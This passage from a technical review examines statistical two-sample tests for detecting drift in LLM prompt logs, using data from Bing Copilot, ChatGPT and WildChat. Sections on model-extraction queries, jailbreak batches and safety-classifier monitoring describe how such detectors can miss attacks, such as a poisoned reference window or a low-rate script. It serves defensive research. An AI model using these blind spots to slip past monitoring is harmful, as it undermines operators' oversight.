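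Hubs alone do not cause false alarms in a permutation test, because shuffling moves their labels too. But they increase V and therefore the variance of R₁ − R₂, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Chen and Friedman's proof of the chi-squared limit also applies only to graphs without large hubs, which is a reason to shuffle labels instead of relying on the 5.99 threshold.

Bai and Chu (2023), in *A Robust Framework for Graph-based Two-Sample Tests Using Weights*, give an example in which S fails. They drew 200 points per sample in 31 dimensions, shifted the centre of the second sample and made its standard deviation a third larger. Five trees had 956 links within the first sample and 144 within the second, against an expected 497.5 for each, and S detected the change easily. They then added 969 coordinates with the same distribution in both samples. The counts became 571 and 431,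 and the p-value rose to 0.39.

The first count's excess over its expected value fell from 459 to 74, while the standard deviation of each count rose only from 44 to 54, so most of the loss came from a weaker signal. Bai and Chu attribute the loss to hubs, the largest of which grew from 64 links to 80. Hubs in both samples may have helped weaken the signal, but the 969 irrelevant coordinates in every distance would have made the two layers harder to tell apart anyway. The same could happen with an embedding if a change in prompts affects only a few of its directions.

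Both papers propose ways to reduce the influence of hubs. Bai and Chu give each link a weight of 1/max(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of links at its two ends, so a hub's links count for less. Zhu and Chen change how the graph is built, adding a penalty for choosing neighbours that already have many links. In 500 dimensions, this penalty cut the average number of links at the five largest hubs from 50 to about 22. In their simulations, the new graph made S more powerful when the spread changed but made little difference when only the mean changed.

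Bai and Chu compared several tests on log-normal data, which are skewed, with 100 points per sample and a change in both location and scale. Detections in 100 trials were:

| Dimensions | MMD | Energy test | S | S with weighted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 83 | 91 | 98 |
| 1,100 | 37 | 45 | 81 | 94 |
| 2,000 | 26 | 19 | 50 | 80 |

The decline down each column comes from both the higher dimension and the smaller change per coordinate. When both samples came from the same normal distribution, the weighted tests wrongly detected a difference in 3.8% to 6.2% of 1,000 trials at each of eight dimensions from 600 to 2,000, close to the nominal 5%.

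### Graph tests against kernel tests

Other comparisons favour kernel tests. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, developed the cross-MMD, which splits each sample in half and uses only similarities between points in different halves. Its statistic has a normal limit, so the test needs no shuffling and is much faster than the ordinary MMD test, though slightly less powerful. The cross-MMD had significantly more power than the Friedman-Rafsky test in 10 and 100 dimensions, but the latter used a single tree, and five trees would probably have narrowed the gap.

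The MMD detected scale changes well in Zakharov and colleagues' simulations but poorly in Bai and Chu's. The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference. Zakharov and colleagues increased the standard deviation by up to a factor of ten, whereas Bai and Chu's 500-dimensional log-normal data changed the variance of each coordinate's logarithm by less than 4%. Graph tests seem to have their clearest advantage when many coordinates each become slightly more variable.

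This advantage also appeared in an experiment by Zhu and Chen that drew random subsets from real data. Each observation recorded where one day's taxi trips to Central Park began, on a grid of 900 cells, and the tests compared the first two quarters of 2014. With 50 days from each quarter, S detected the difference in 98% of draws on an ordinary nearest-neighbour graph and in over 99% on the new graph, while the MMD detected it in 11%.

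Some comparisons are less fair than they look. Kanekar reports that the energy test was surprisingly bad at detecting the variance changes in 25 dimensions, but gave it only 1,000 points, to save computing time, and gave the nearest-neighbour tests 20,000. Stolte and colleagues note that papers proposing a new method usually compare it with only a few others, mostly of the same type, and they knew of no study that compared many types. Every comparison in this section comes from a paper that proposes its own test.

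### From normal distributions to text embeddings

Embedding software often scales each text's embedding to length 1, which places all prompts on the surface of a sphere. This removes the kind of scale change that Chen and Friedman simulated, because multiplying every coordinate by 1.1 changes only a point's distance from the origin.

But a change in variety can produce the same layers on a sphere. Suppose users' interests broaden, so that the average cosine similarity between two random prompts falls from 0.30 in the reference window to 0.25 in the current window. If the average embeddings of the two windows point in the same direction, a reference prompt and a current prompt have an average similarity of √(0.30 × 0.25), or about 0.27. Current prompts are then more similar, on average, to reference prompts than to one another, just as the outer points were closer to the inner points than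 to one another.

Average distance predicts a prompt's nearest neighbours better when the embeddings vary in many independent directions. All distances then lie close to their average, so small differences between averages decide which points are neighbours. With few such directions, distances vary more, and an unusual prompt can have close neighbours of its own kind even if most of its window is far away.

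The intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings is roughly the number of directions in which a point can move while staying among its neighbours. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found it to be far below the number of coordinates for every embedding model tested. In models that accept instructions, it was on average more than 10 lower when the instruction was for classification or clustering than when it was for retrieval or judging similarity. The operator's choice of instruction may therefore affect a test's power.

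*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) gives values for intrinsic dimension, but only for variations on single texts. Language models rewrote abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the intrinsic dimension of the rewrites ranged from about 4 to 32 in embeddings with 768 coordinates. A month of prompts on unrelated subjects could well vary in more directions than rewrites of one abstract. When Kanekar embedded about 18,000 newsgroup articles in 384 coordinates, capturing 90% of the variance took 200 directions. These findings are compatible because each subject can vary in a few directions of its own while the whole collection varies in many.

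An intrinsic dimension of about 20 would make hubs less of a problem, since they grew most noticeably towards 50 dimensions. The edge count could still perform poorly. With one tree, it detected only 7% of scale changes in Chen and Friedman's simulations with 20 dimensions and 50 points per sample. Larger windows would help more in 20 dimensions than in 384, but none of these simulations shows how large they would have to be for text.

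Prompts also contain exact duplicates, which never occur in samples from a normal distribution. Identical prompts are at distance zero, so many trees have the same minimal length. If the software breaks ties by position in the log, it can link duplicates to others from the same window and produce too few between-sample edges even when the inputs haven't changed. Shuffling the pooled prompts before building the tree prevents this.

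Thresholds derived from large-sample theory may also be inaccurate for text. Zakharov and colleagues tested ASK-NN on embeddings of scientific abstracts and found that its false-alarm rate could differ from the nominal 5% when they set the threshold with a normal approximation. Setting the threshold by shuffling the labels brought the rate back close to 5%.

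## Experiments that mix known changes into text and prompts

To measure how well a test detects a known change in real text, an experimenter needs a collection of ordinary prompts and a source of different ones, such as attack queries. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Draw a reference window from the ordinary prompts.
2. Draw a current window from the remaining ordinary prompts, and replace a chosen fraction of it with prompts from the other source.
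3. Run the test and record whether it fires.
4. Repeat with new draws and compute the share of runs in which the test fired.

The share of runs in which the test fires estimates its power at the chosen contamination fraction. When that fraction is zero, the share estimates the actual false-alarm rate. These estimates can be rough. If a test fires in 59% of 50 independent runs, its true power could easily be anywhere from 45% to 73%.

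Both windows in such an experiment come from one shuffled collection, so a low false-alarm rate shows only that the experimenter set the threshold correctly. The test could still raise many false alarms during an ordinary week.

### From images to retail records

The best-known experiment of this kind used images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. They reduced each image to at most 32 numbers in several ways, then compared the numbers one at a time with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests or jointly with an MMD test. They also ran a classifier two-sample test (C2ST) that used a neural network and held out half of the images. The table gives the share of changes that three of the methods detected at a 5% level:

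| Method | 100 images | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on an image classifier's class probabilities | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD on the outputs of an untrained network | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | not run |
| C2ST | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The C2ST did badly on small samples, probably because 100 new images left only 50 for training. When the change affected just 10% of the images, the best method detected 54% of changes with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Each setting had only five random repetitions.

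The tests found a difference between the digit collection's standard training and test sets, which should have shown no change. Many of the images that the C2ST's classifier identified as most distinctive were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference was harmless, but it shows that an experimenter can be wrong about which data contain no change.

Rabanser and colleagues left text for future work, and several later comparisons with the same tests also used data other than text. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the 2018 results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests, with average errors of 0.03 to 0.05. They then added known changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. A fast approximation of the MMD detected 80.4% of strong changes, with a false-alarm rate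 of 3.2%, but it was unreliable when the change affected fewer than 0.6% of rows.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests always signaled a change, whether or not there was one. Some columns behaved like ID numbers, and the way Pullu and colleagues sampled the rows made these columns differ between any two windows. Prompt logs often contain timestamps and session numbers, which would cause the same problem. A decision tree given a timestamp could separate two weeks perfectly with a single split.

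Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, found that detection on aerial photographs generally improved as windows grew from 16 to 64 images. The window size needed varied widely between tests.

### Attack queries hidden among ordinary ones

The most detailed measurements on text queries concern model extraction, in which an attacker sends a hosted model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. The individual queries often look ordinary. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) used an MMD test to detect these attacks in experiments with fourteen pairings of ordinary and attack queries.

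They split the ordinary queries in each pairing at random, putting 80% in a reference pool and 20% in an evaluation pool. An embedding model turned each query into a point. To set the threshold, they drew 1,000 pairs of windows from the reference pool, computed the MMD between the two windows in each pair and took the 95th percentile. To check a current window of 1,500 queries, they computed its MMD from each of 20 reference windows and compared the average with the threshold. The results, averaged over all pairings and three random seeds, were:

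| Attack queries in the current window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5% false alarms, but the realised rate was 0.3%, probably because of averaging. The threshold comes from single comparisons, while each current window's score is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less. If the windows were independent, averaging would reduce the score's standard deviation by almost half. The false-alarm rate was 5.3% when each check used one reference window instead of 20, which fits this explanation.

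The test is therefore stricter than its nominal level, which somewhat reduces its power. On five of the pairings, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised the detection rate at 5% contamination from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false alarm rate from zero to 1.6%.

Nobody ran the Friedman-Rafsky test on these queries, but the earlier calculation gives a rough comparison. The test would have power of about 0.40 at 5% contamination and 0.89 at 10%, assuming two windows of 1,500, a 5% significance level and a new source that the embedding separates perfectly. The MMD test did better on average, with fewer false alarms and without perfect separation. Part of its advantage may come from its 20 reference windows, since a longer reference window would also help the Friedman-Rafsky test.

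Liu and colleagues compared the MMD with six other detectors. One of them measures the average distance of queries from the centre of ordinary traffic, adjusted for that traffic's spread. It flagged 70.5% of windows with 5% contamination, more than the MMD, but also 14.2% of ordinary windows. Because the two detectors' false-alarm rates differ so much, these figures don't show which would have more power at the same false-alarm rate.

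The average of 59.0% also hides large differences between pairings:

| Ordinary queries | Attack queries | Flagged at 5% | Flagged at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-comprehension questions | Similar questions in a fixed template | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Queries drawn from Wikipedia text | 100% | 100% |
| Medical questions to ChatGPT | Generated medical questions | 46.7% | 100% |
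| News articles | Queries drawn from Wikipedia text | 28.0% | 99.3% |
| Reading-comprehension questions | Queries drawn from Wikipedia text | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions | Queries drawn from Wikipedia text | 4.0% | 51.3% |

Detection was hardest where the attack queries resembled the ordinary ones in meaning. The medical questions, taken from the public WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations, are the only ordinary queries in the study that people sent to a chatbot. For this pairing, the 46.7% detection rate at 5% contamination is very uncertain because its standard deviation across the three seeds was 37 percentage points. The other thirteen pairings use datasets built for language tasks, whose texts are probably more alike than the queries a general chatbot receives.

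Window size mattered as much as the type of attack. With windows of 100 queries, detection rates on the five pairings above were 1.2% at 5% contamination and 4.8% at 10%. With 1,500 queries, the rates were 74.4% and 93.6%. A small service might need days to collect that many queries, and an attack that ended sooner would make up a smaller share of the window.

The test also needs a clean reference pool. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the pool and recalculated the threshold:

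| Attack queries in the reference pool | False alarms on clean windows | Flagged at 5% | Flagged at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The MMD is symmetric, so it does not show which of two windows contains the attack. If 5% of the reference pool is attack queries, a window with the same share looks normal, while a clean window differs from the pool about as much as a window with 5% attack queries differs from a clean pool. An attacker who was already active when the operator collected the reference window could therefore go unnoticed while ordinary traffic set off alarms.

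The 0.3% false-alarm rate was measured without any drift in traffic, because the evaluation queries were a random fifth of the same collection as the reference queries. For each pairing and seed, all 50 ordinary windows came from that fifth and probably shared many queries, so they are worth fewer than 50 independent trials. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary traffic may drift and make the reference pool out of date. Replaying the same MMD test on later weeks of traffic can measure this problem. The experiments also did not cover tool use or the full range of multi-turn conversations.

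### Jailbreaks and safety scores

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its safety rules. The batch test in *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* is designed to detect jailbreaks mixed with ordinary prompts. It compares hidden states, the numbers the language model computes while processing a prompt, rather than a separate embedding. Like the MMD test for model extraction, it needs an attack-free reference but no examples of attacks. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

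The test also learns which features of the hidden states distinguish the attacks. On this dataset, the jailbreaks formed two groups, one that surrounds the harmful request with an elaborate set-up and one that makes it directly. The two groups differ from ordinary prompts in almost perpendicular directions. A detector that used only one group's direction would therefore get little signal from the other group, which is a reason to use a test that adapts to the data.

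An operator can also reduce each prompt to a single score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* does this with four safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. The experiment tested each classifier on five types of change, with 20 random seeds and both window sizes, for 800 runs in total.

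In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With windows of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, so about 40% of the window came from after the change when the alarm was raised. That share is much larger than the 5% or 10% in the model-extraction experiment.

As the paper states, these figures measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in the safety classifier's scores, not a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were benign and most of the changed prompts were harmful, so the scores should rise even if the classifier judges every prompt correctly. The monitor could also miss a real loss of accuracy, because the distribution of scores may hardly change if users start phrasing harmful requests in a way that the classifier scores as safe.

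False alarms were also harder to control than the design suggests. The threshold was the 97th percentile of the highest values from each of 50 unchanged streams, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3% per stream. On 200 other unchanged streams for each classifier, the actual rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. This is unsurprising because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on only two or three extreme streams. On more varied production traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless the threshold was reset using representative traffic.

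In the same study, a betting test seemed to detect small contamination fractions better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This apparent advantage came from unequal reference data, since the betting test had information from 500 reference scores and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had 100 or 200.

### Changes that leave the average in place

Mixing in a new source usually moves the average embedding, which makes the change easier to detect. Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* uses three changes designed to move the average less. The first alters the shares of subtopics, the second alters the writing style, and the third alters the geometric arrangement of the embeddings while keeping their average exactly fixed.

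Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by linking points at ever greater distances and recording how the links form clusters and loops. Yang's most successful feature used only the distances at which separate clusters merge, which are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. The method therefore uses the same kind of tree as the Friedman-Rafsky test, but it builds a separate tree for each window and compares their edge lengths instead of counting the edges that connect the two windows in a pooled tree.

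Yang reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen changed window scores higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the geometric change, the tree-based feature reached 0.858, and the MMD, the best of six conventional methods, reached 0.782. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the two methods would detect about 45% and 29% of such changes, respectively, at the 5% significance level.

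Conventional methods did better when the shares of subtopics changed, and no method detected changes in style more than moderately well. For most operators, a shift between subtopics is probably a more realistic concern than a rearrangement that leaves the average exactly unchanged.

Kaleche (2026) tested persistent homology again in *How fine a change can moments see?* and found that the results depend heavily on how one summarises the shape. For a change that left the covariance of the embeddings intact, one summary detected 75% of changed windows at a 1% false-alarm rate, and another detected none. Where persistent homology worked, it took 116 times as much computation as a simple measure based on the fourth powers of distances, which worked at least as well.

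An MMD test did better still when its bandwidth, the distance over which the kernel's similarity score fades, suited the change. In 26 measurements, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times the size of the altered feature, and half of the ratios were between 1.01 and 1.52. The usual choice is the median distance between points, which can be much larger than the width of a tight cluster of near-identical requests. A better bandwidth might have narrowed the gap that Yang found. An operator doesn't know the size of a change in advance, but Kaleche estimated it from the data and reached an AUC of at least 0.95.

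### How the embedding affects detection

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with five embedding models. At 5% contamination, the detection rate ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, while false alarms stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had the lowest detection rate at 5% contamination but reached 97.0% at 10%, above the default model's 91.4%, so testing at one contamination level is not enough to rank embedding models.

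The embedding also affects which changes the test detects. In the pairing with a fixed template, the ordinary and attack queries asked similar questions, and the test succeeded because the embedding reflected both the template's wording and the subject. This helps an operator looking for automated attacks. But if a customer's software started adding a harmless standard instruction to every request, the same embedding could set off an alarm even though users were still asking for the same things.

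*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared older and newer embeddings on newsgroup posts, online comments and product reviews. It divided the reference texts into clusters and measured how much the share of texts in each cluster changed. Word2Vec, which represents individual words, was generally insensitive to changes. TF-IDF, which is based on word counts, and the language model BERT did well in some cases and badly in others. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embeddings did well throughout, though none was always best.

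Sensitivity rose with the number of coordinates and began to level off at about 256. For embeddings with many coordinates, using a much smaller random subset of them worked almost as well, which suggests that many coordinates are redundant. The method gives a drift score but does not include a statistical test, so the comparison does not show whether the more sensitive embeddings would also cause more false alarms. Several of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring product that uses the method.

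The best representation can also depend on the test. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 images, an image classifier's class probabilities were the best representation for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, at 0.70, and the worst for the MMD, at 0.50. An operator therefore needs to evaluate the representation and the test together.

ProxyDrift uses readable labels, such as output format, instead of embeddings. To adjust its score for chance, Levit and colleagues shuffle the shares of each label's categories 50,000 times, so that the share for slides might go to spreadsheets. A score of zero means that the evaluation set matches live traffic no better than a random reassignment of these shares would. Unlike a permutation test, this adjustment does not move prompts between windows, so it does not supply the false-alarm rate that ProxyDrift's grades lack.

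### Friedman-Rafsky and classifier tests on prompts

No published experiment appears to measure the power of the Friedman-Rafsky test or C2STs, including those based on decision trees, on prompts with a known change. The closest evidence for graph tests comes from Zakharov and colleagues, who compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by GPT-4. Most of their tests, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. But the study did not include the Friedman-Rafsky test, and each sample came entirely from one source, equivalent to a contamination fraction of 100%.

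The closest evidence for C2STs is Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiment on conference papers, which also compared completely separate categories. Practitioners use such tests on language-model data. *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, on hamel.dev, recommends training a random forest or logistic regression to distinguish two datasets and treating an AUC of 0.60 or more as drift. It adds that a lower value does not prove nothing has changed.

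The false-alarm rate of a fixed AUC cut-off of 0.60 depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, an AUC measured on 50 unseen examples from each dataset exceeds 0.60 about 4% of the time, while with 1,000 from each it almost never does. The cut-off also makes small contamination fractions undetectable. If a new source supplies a share ρ of the current window and the classifier recognises it perfectly, the AUC is 0.5 + ρ/2, so the source must supply at least 20% of the window to reach 0.60. A script that sends 5% of prompts would produce an AUC of 0.525 and go unnoticed, however many prompts the operator collected.

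*Online Shift Detection* used logistic regression on embeddings to estimate how strongly each prompt resembled the new traffic. For three of the four safety classifiers, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly, which made the estimates useless for reweighting. The prompts did come from different sources, but perfect separation of the training prompts would not prove that. If the embedding has at least as many coordinates as there are prompts, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two sets of distinct prompts, including random halves of one log.

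## Observed changes in real prompt traffic

In the experiments with constructed shifts, "no change" meant two random draws from one shuffled collection. Live traffic has no equivalent baseline, because a chatbot's users and their tasks keep changing. If they change quickly, the null hypothesis that two time windows share one distribution is false even when nothing is wrong.

### New users on Bing Copilot

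Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot, from April to September 2024. A language model sorted the conversations by what the user wanted, and four purposes changed markedly:

| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
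| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Reaching a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

People learning to ask for more would explain only part of this change. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed the full histories of 11,905 users and found that the complexity of their messages rose by only 6% to 10%, while the corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large. Most of the difference came from new users. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later already behaved like the later population.

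The sampling probably exaggerates the trend. To study new users, Hicke and Tomlinson left out everyone who had used Copilot from January to March, so the sample contained only newcomers on 1 April and regular users built up afterwards. Regular users bring more complex tasks from their first day, so the sample's mix of tasks would change even if Copilot's full traffic stayed the same. The comparison of people active for one to four days mostly avoids this problem.

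### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a longer period, from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes messages from accounts that individuals manage, but not business accounts or the coding agent Codex. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the underlying files, for which a language model classified one million requests a month:

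| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 | Average change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% | −0.75 |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −0.49 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | −0.34 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | +0.26 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +0.08 |

The mix of users also changed between the start and end of the dataset, with the share of requests from people with typically feminine first names rising from 42.2% to 51.8% and the share from adults under 25 falling from 39.3% to 30.6%. The first trend began before the period the dataset covers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that early adopters were disproportionately male and that the gap had since narrowed dramatically.

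New products also change what people ask for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Some of the fall in programming requests may come from people moving that work to Codex, which this dataset does not cover.

Individual habits may be less fixed than the Copilot study suggests. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. The diversity of each person's topics, measured by Shannon entropy, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. In natural logarithms, this is equivalent to a rise from about three equally common topics to between five and six. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes people using ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time.

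On Copilot, by contrast, the number of different purposes per user fell by 10% to 30%. The two studies differ in length and in whom they followed. Karnam and colleagues used three years of data and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Part of the rise they found could also come from people sending more messages each month, because a longer record reveals more of a person's interests.

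A new model can change the prompts it receives by making more suggestions, as well as by refusing more requests. If it ends more of its answers with "Would you like a table of these?", it will receive more replies such as "yes, please", even if the users and their needs are the same. Karnam and colleagues measured the share of ChatGPT conversations with more than one exchange in which the user took up at least one of the model's suggestions. That share rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. The exact figures are uncertain because the labels came from a language model that matched human annotators 75% of the time.

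How a log samples messages can also change over time. OpenAI weighted messages by day in the first version of its dataset because its logging infrastructure had changed. Without such weights, a month with too many weekend messages in the sample would look like a month in which people worked less.

### Scripts and templates in WildChat

WildChat is the main public source of dated prompts. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson searched the version with 4.8 million conversations for templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. They found 774, which together account for 39% of the dataset.

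The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, instructs the model to act as a playful member of a group chat on a gaming platform. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything after that date from their main analysis.

Such bursts can mislead anyone who looks only at topics. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) studied the 37,845 WildChat conversations recorded as Australian in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. Self-expression, which includes small talk, role play and personal reflection, mostly stayed below 10% of conversations in 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June.

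Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT as they became familiar with it. A script is at least as plausible an explanation. The rise occurred during the period of the bursts, and a language model would probably label the gaming template as self-expression. Conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat also averaged only 1.05 turns, as expected of automated requests. In OpenAI's worldwide data, self-expression makes up about 7.5% of messages. A two-sample test would have correctly detected a change in the Australian conversations, but an operator who then read the topic chart could easily have mistaken its cause.

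WildChat also overrepresents people who behave like heavy users. Among its least active users, 14.5% of conversations concern programming and 21.6% creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among the least active users of Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a website for machine-learning developers. WildChat is therefore a poor guide to how quickly prompts to an ordinary consumer chatbot change.

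### Measuring the distance with MAUVE

The MAUVE scores that Seegmiller and Preum reported also come from WildChat. Researchers first designed MAUVE for comparing machine-written text with human text, and its calculation has four steps:

1. Embed the prompts from both windows and group the embeddings into clusters.
2. Compute the share of each window that falls in each cluster. Call these two lists of shares P and Q.
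3. For every λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and compute KL(P, R) and KL(Q, R), where KL is the average log-ratio used earlier for betting tests.
4. Plot the points (exp(−c KL(Q, R)), exp(−c KL(P, R))), where c is usually 5, and take the area under the curve.

Windows with identical cluster shares score 1, and windows with no cluster in common score about 0.004 when c is 5. The scale between these values is far from linear. If the clusters were the four purposes in the Copilot table plus one for everything else, the change over those six months would score about 0.98. Real calculations use many more clusters, so random variation alone lowers the score.

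Seegmiller and Preum compared 192 pairs of prompt sets, using only English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 and 1,000 prompts from each set. In their performance tests, a model tuned on one set answered prompts from the other, and its opponent was a copy tuned on prompts that matched the test:

| What differs | Pairs | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
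| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| Nothing (random splits) | 72 | 0.96 | | |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The user groups combine how early people first appeared in the log with how many prompts they sent per day. The places are nine cities, states and regions, such as Paris, California and Krasnodar Krai.

A score of 0.54 across time indicates a large change for prompts at most 13 months apart. Templates may explain some of the change, because the prompts that Seegmiller and Preum picked out as typical of later months include a widely used template for writing image descriptions. They removed exact duplicates, but copies of a template with different details would remain.

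The score of 0.05 across places is stranger, because it is close to the score for windows that share nothing. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that differences in culture and dialect explain it, but a few prolific people in each place could also produce such a pattern. Two of the prompts the paper lists as most typical of Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports teams, and one from Massachusetts asks for a story set in a particular television series. An operator who compares regions or small customer groups could see the same effect, because one prolific user can dominate a window.

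### What the performance results measure

The models in these comparisons were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Seegmiller and Preum tuned them on logged prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given, then asked GPT-4o to judge which of two answers was better, using 100 prompts for each pair of prompt sets and each type of model.

Excluding ties, the models tuned on older prompts lost about 54% of comparisons across time, a modest disadvantage. They almost never won comparisons across user groups and places.

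Such lopsided results are surprising because the two models are copies that differ only in a brief round of tuning. Templates could again be part of the reason. Heavy users in WildChat often send the same instruction with one detail changed, for example asking for only a very short reply to a given message. A copy tuned on that group's prompts has already been trained on the template, while the other copy may not have been.

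The loss rates therefore measure how much a small model gains from tuning on the same users' prompts. They do not measure how much worse a large general-purpose model performs when its users change, because both models in every comparison had just been tuned on a narrow set of prompts. Another weakness is that the judge was a language model, and nobody checked its verdicts against those of the people who wrote the prompts.

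The same MAUVE score could accompany very different loss rates. A model tuned on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons, with a score of 0.54 between the two sets of prompts. The average score between prompts from different time periods was also 0.54, but models tested across time lost far less often.

### Statistical significance and the size of a change

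A p-value depends heavily on sample size, so it is a poor measure of how much traffic has changed. The share of ChatGPT requests that involved writing fell by an average of 0.49 percentage points a month. With one million independent requests in each month, the standard error of the difference is 0.063 points, so the change is almost eight standard errors from zero and the p-value is below one in 100 trillion. With 1,000 requests in each month, the standard error is 2.0 points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the same change only 8% of the time.

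Real requests are not independent, since each person sends several and has settled habits. But even if this dependence tripled the standard error, a test that allowed for it would still detect the monthly change with probability 0.82. At a service with a million prompts a day and the same drift, a weekly test would reject the null hypothesis nearly every week, because the average weekly change in writing is 4.7 standard errors if the prompts are independent.

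The Friedman-Rafsky test behaves differently. Suppose the embedding separates the topics perfectly and only their shares change, by the average monthly amounts in the table. I.e., within each topic, requests stay the same. The large-sample formulas from earlier sections then give these powers:

| Test | 1,000 requests per window | One million requests per window |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman-Rafsky | 0.05 | 0.07 |
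| Share of writing requests | 0.08 | above 0.99 |
| Classifier that knows which topics grew | 0.08 | above 0.99 |

With a million requests in each window, the change lowers the count of between-sample edges by only about 106, while the count's standard deviation is 707. The Friedman-Rafsky test would reach 80% power only if the two months being compared were about four months apart. Its insensitivity to small changes in familiar topics is a weakness when an operator wants to find such changes, but it prevents many alarms about ordinary drift. Real traffic also brings new subjects and scripts, which the test detects more easily, so in practice it would raise alarms more often than these figures imply.

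An operator can keep a sensitive test from firing on trivial changes by replacing the null hypothesis of no change with one that allows a tolerance. For example, the operator could test whether the share of writing requests has fallen by more than two percentage points. With a million requests per window, the test would fire when the observed fall exceeded 2.1 points, and with 1,000 it would fire above 5.3 points. More data moves this threshold closer to the two-point tolerance, but not below it. The operator still has to choose the tolerance, and the evidence linking prompt changes to performance is too weak to determine it.

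For a classifier test, accuracy on unseen prompts measures the size of a change better than the p-value does. In the ChatGPT example, even the ideal classifier would be right only 50.4% of the time, so less than 1% of requests would have to change topic to make the two months match.

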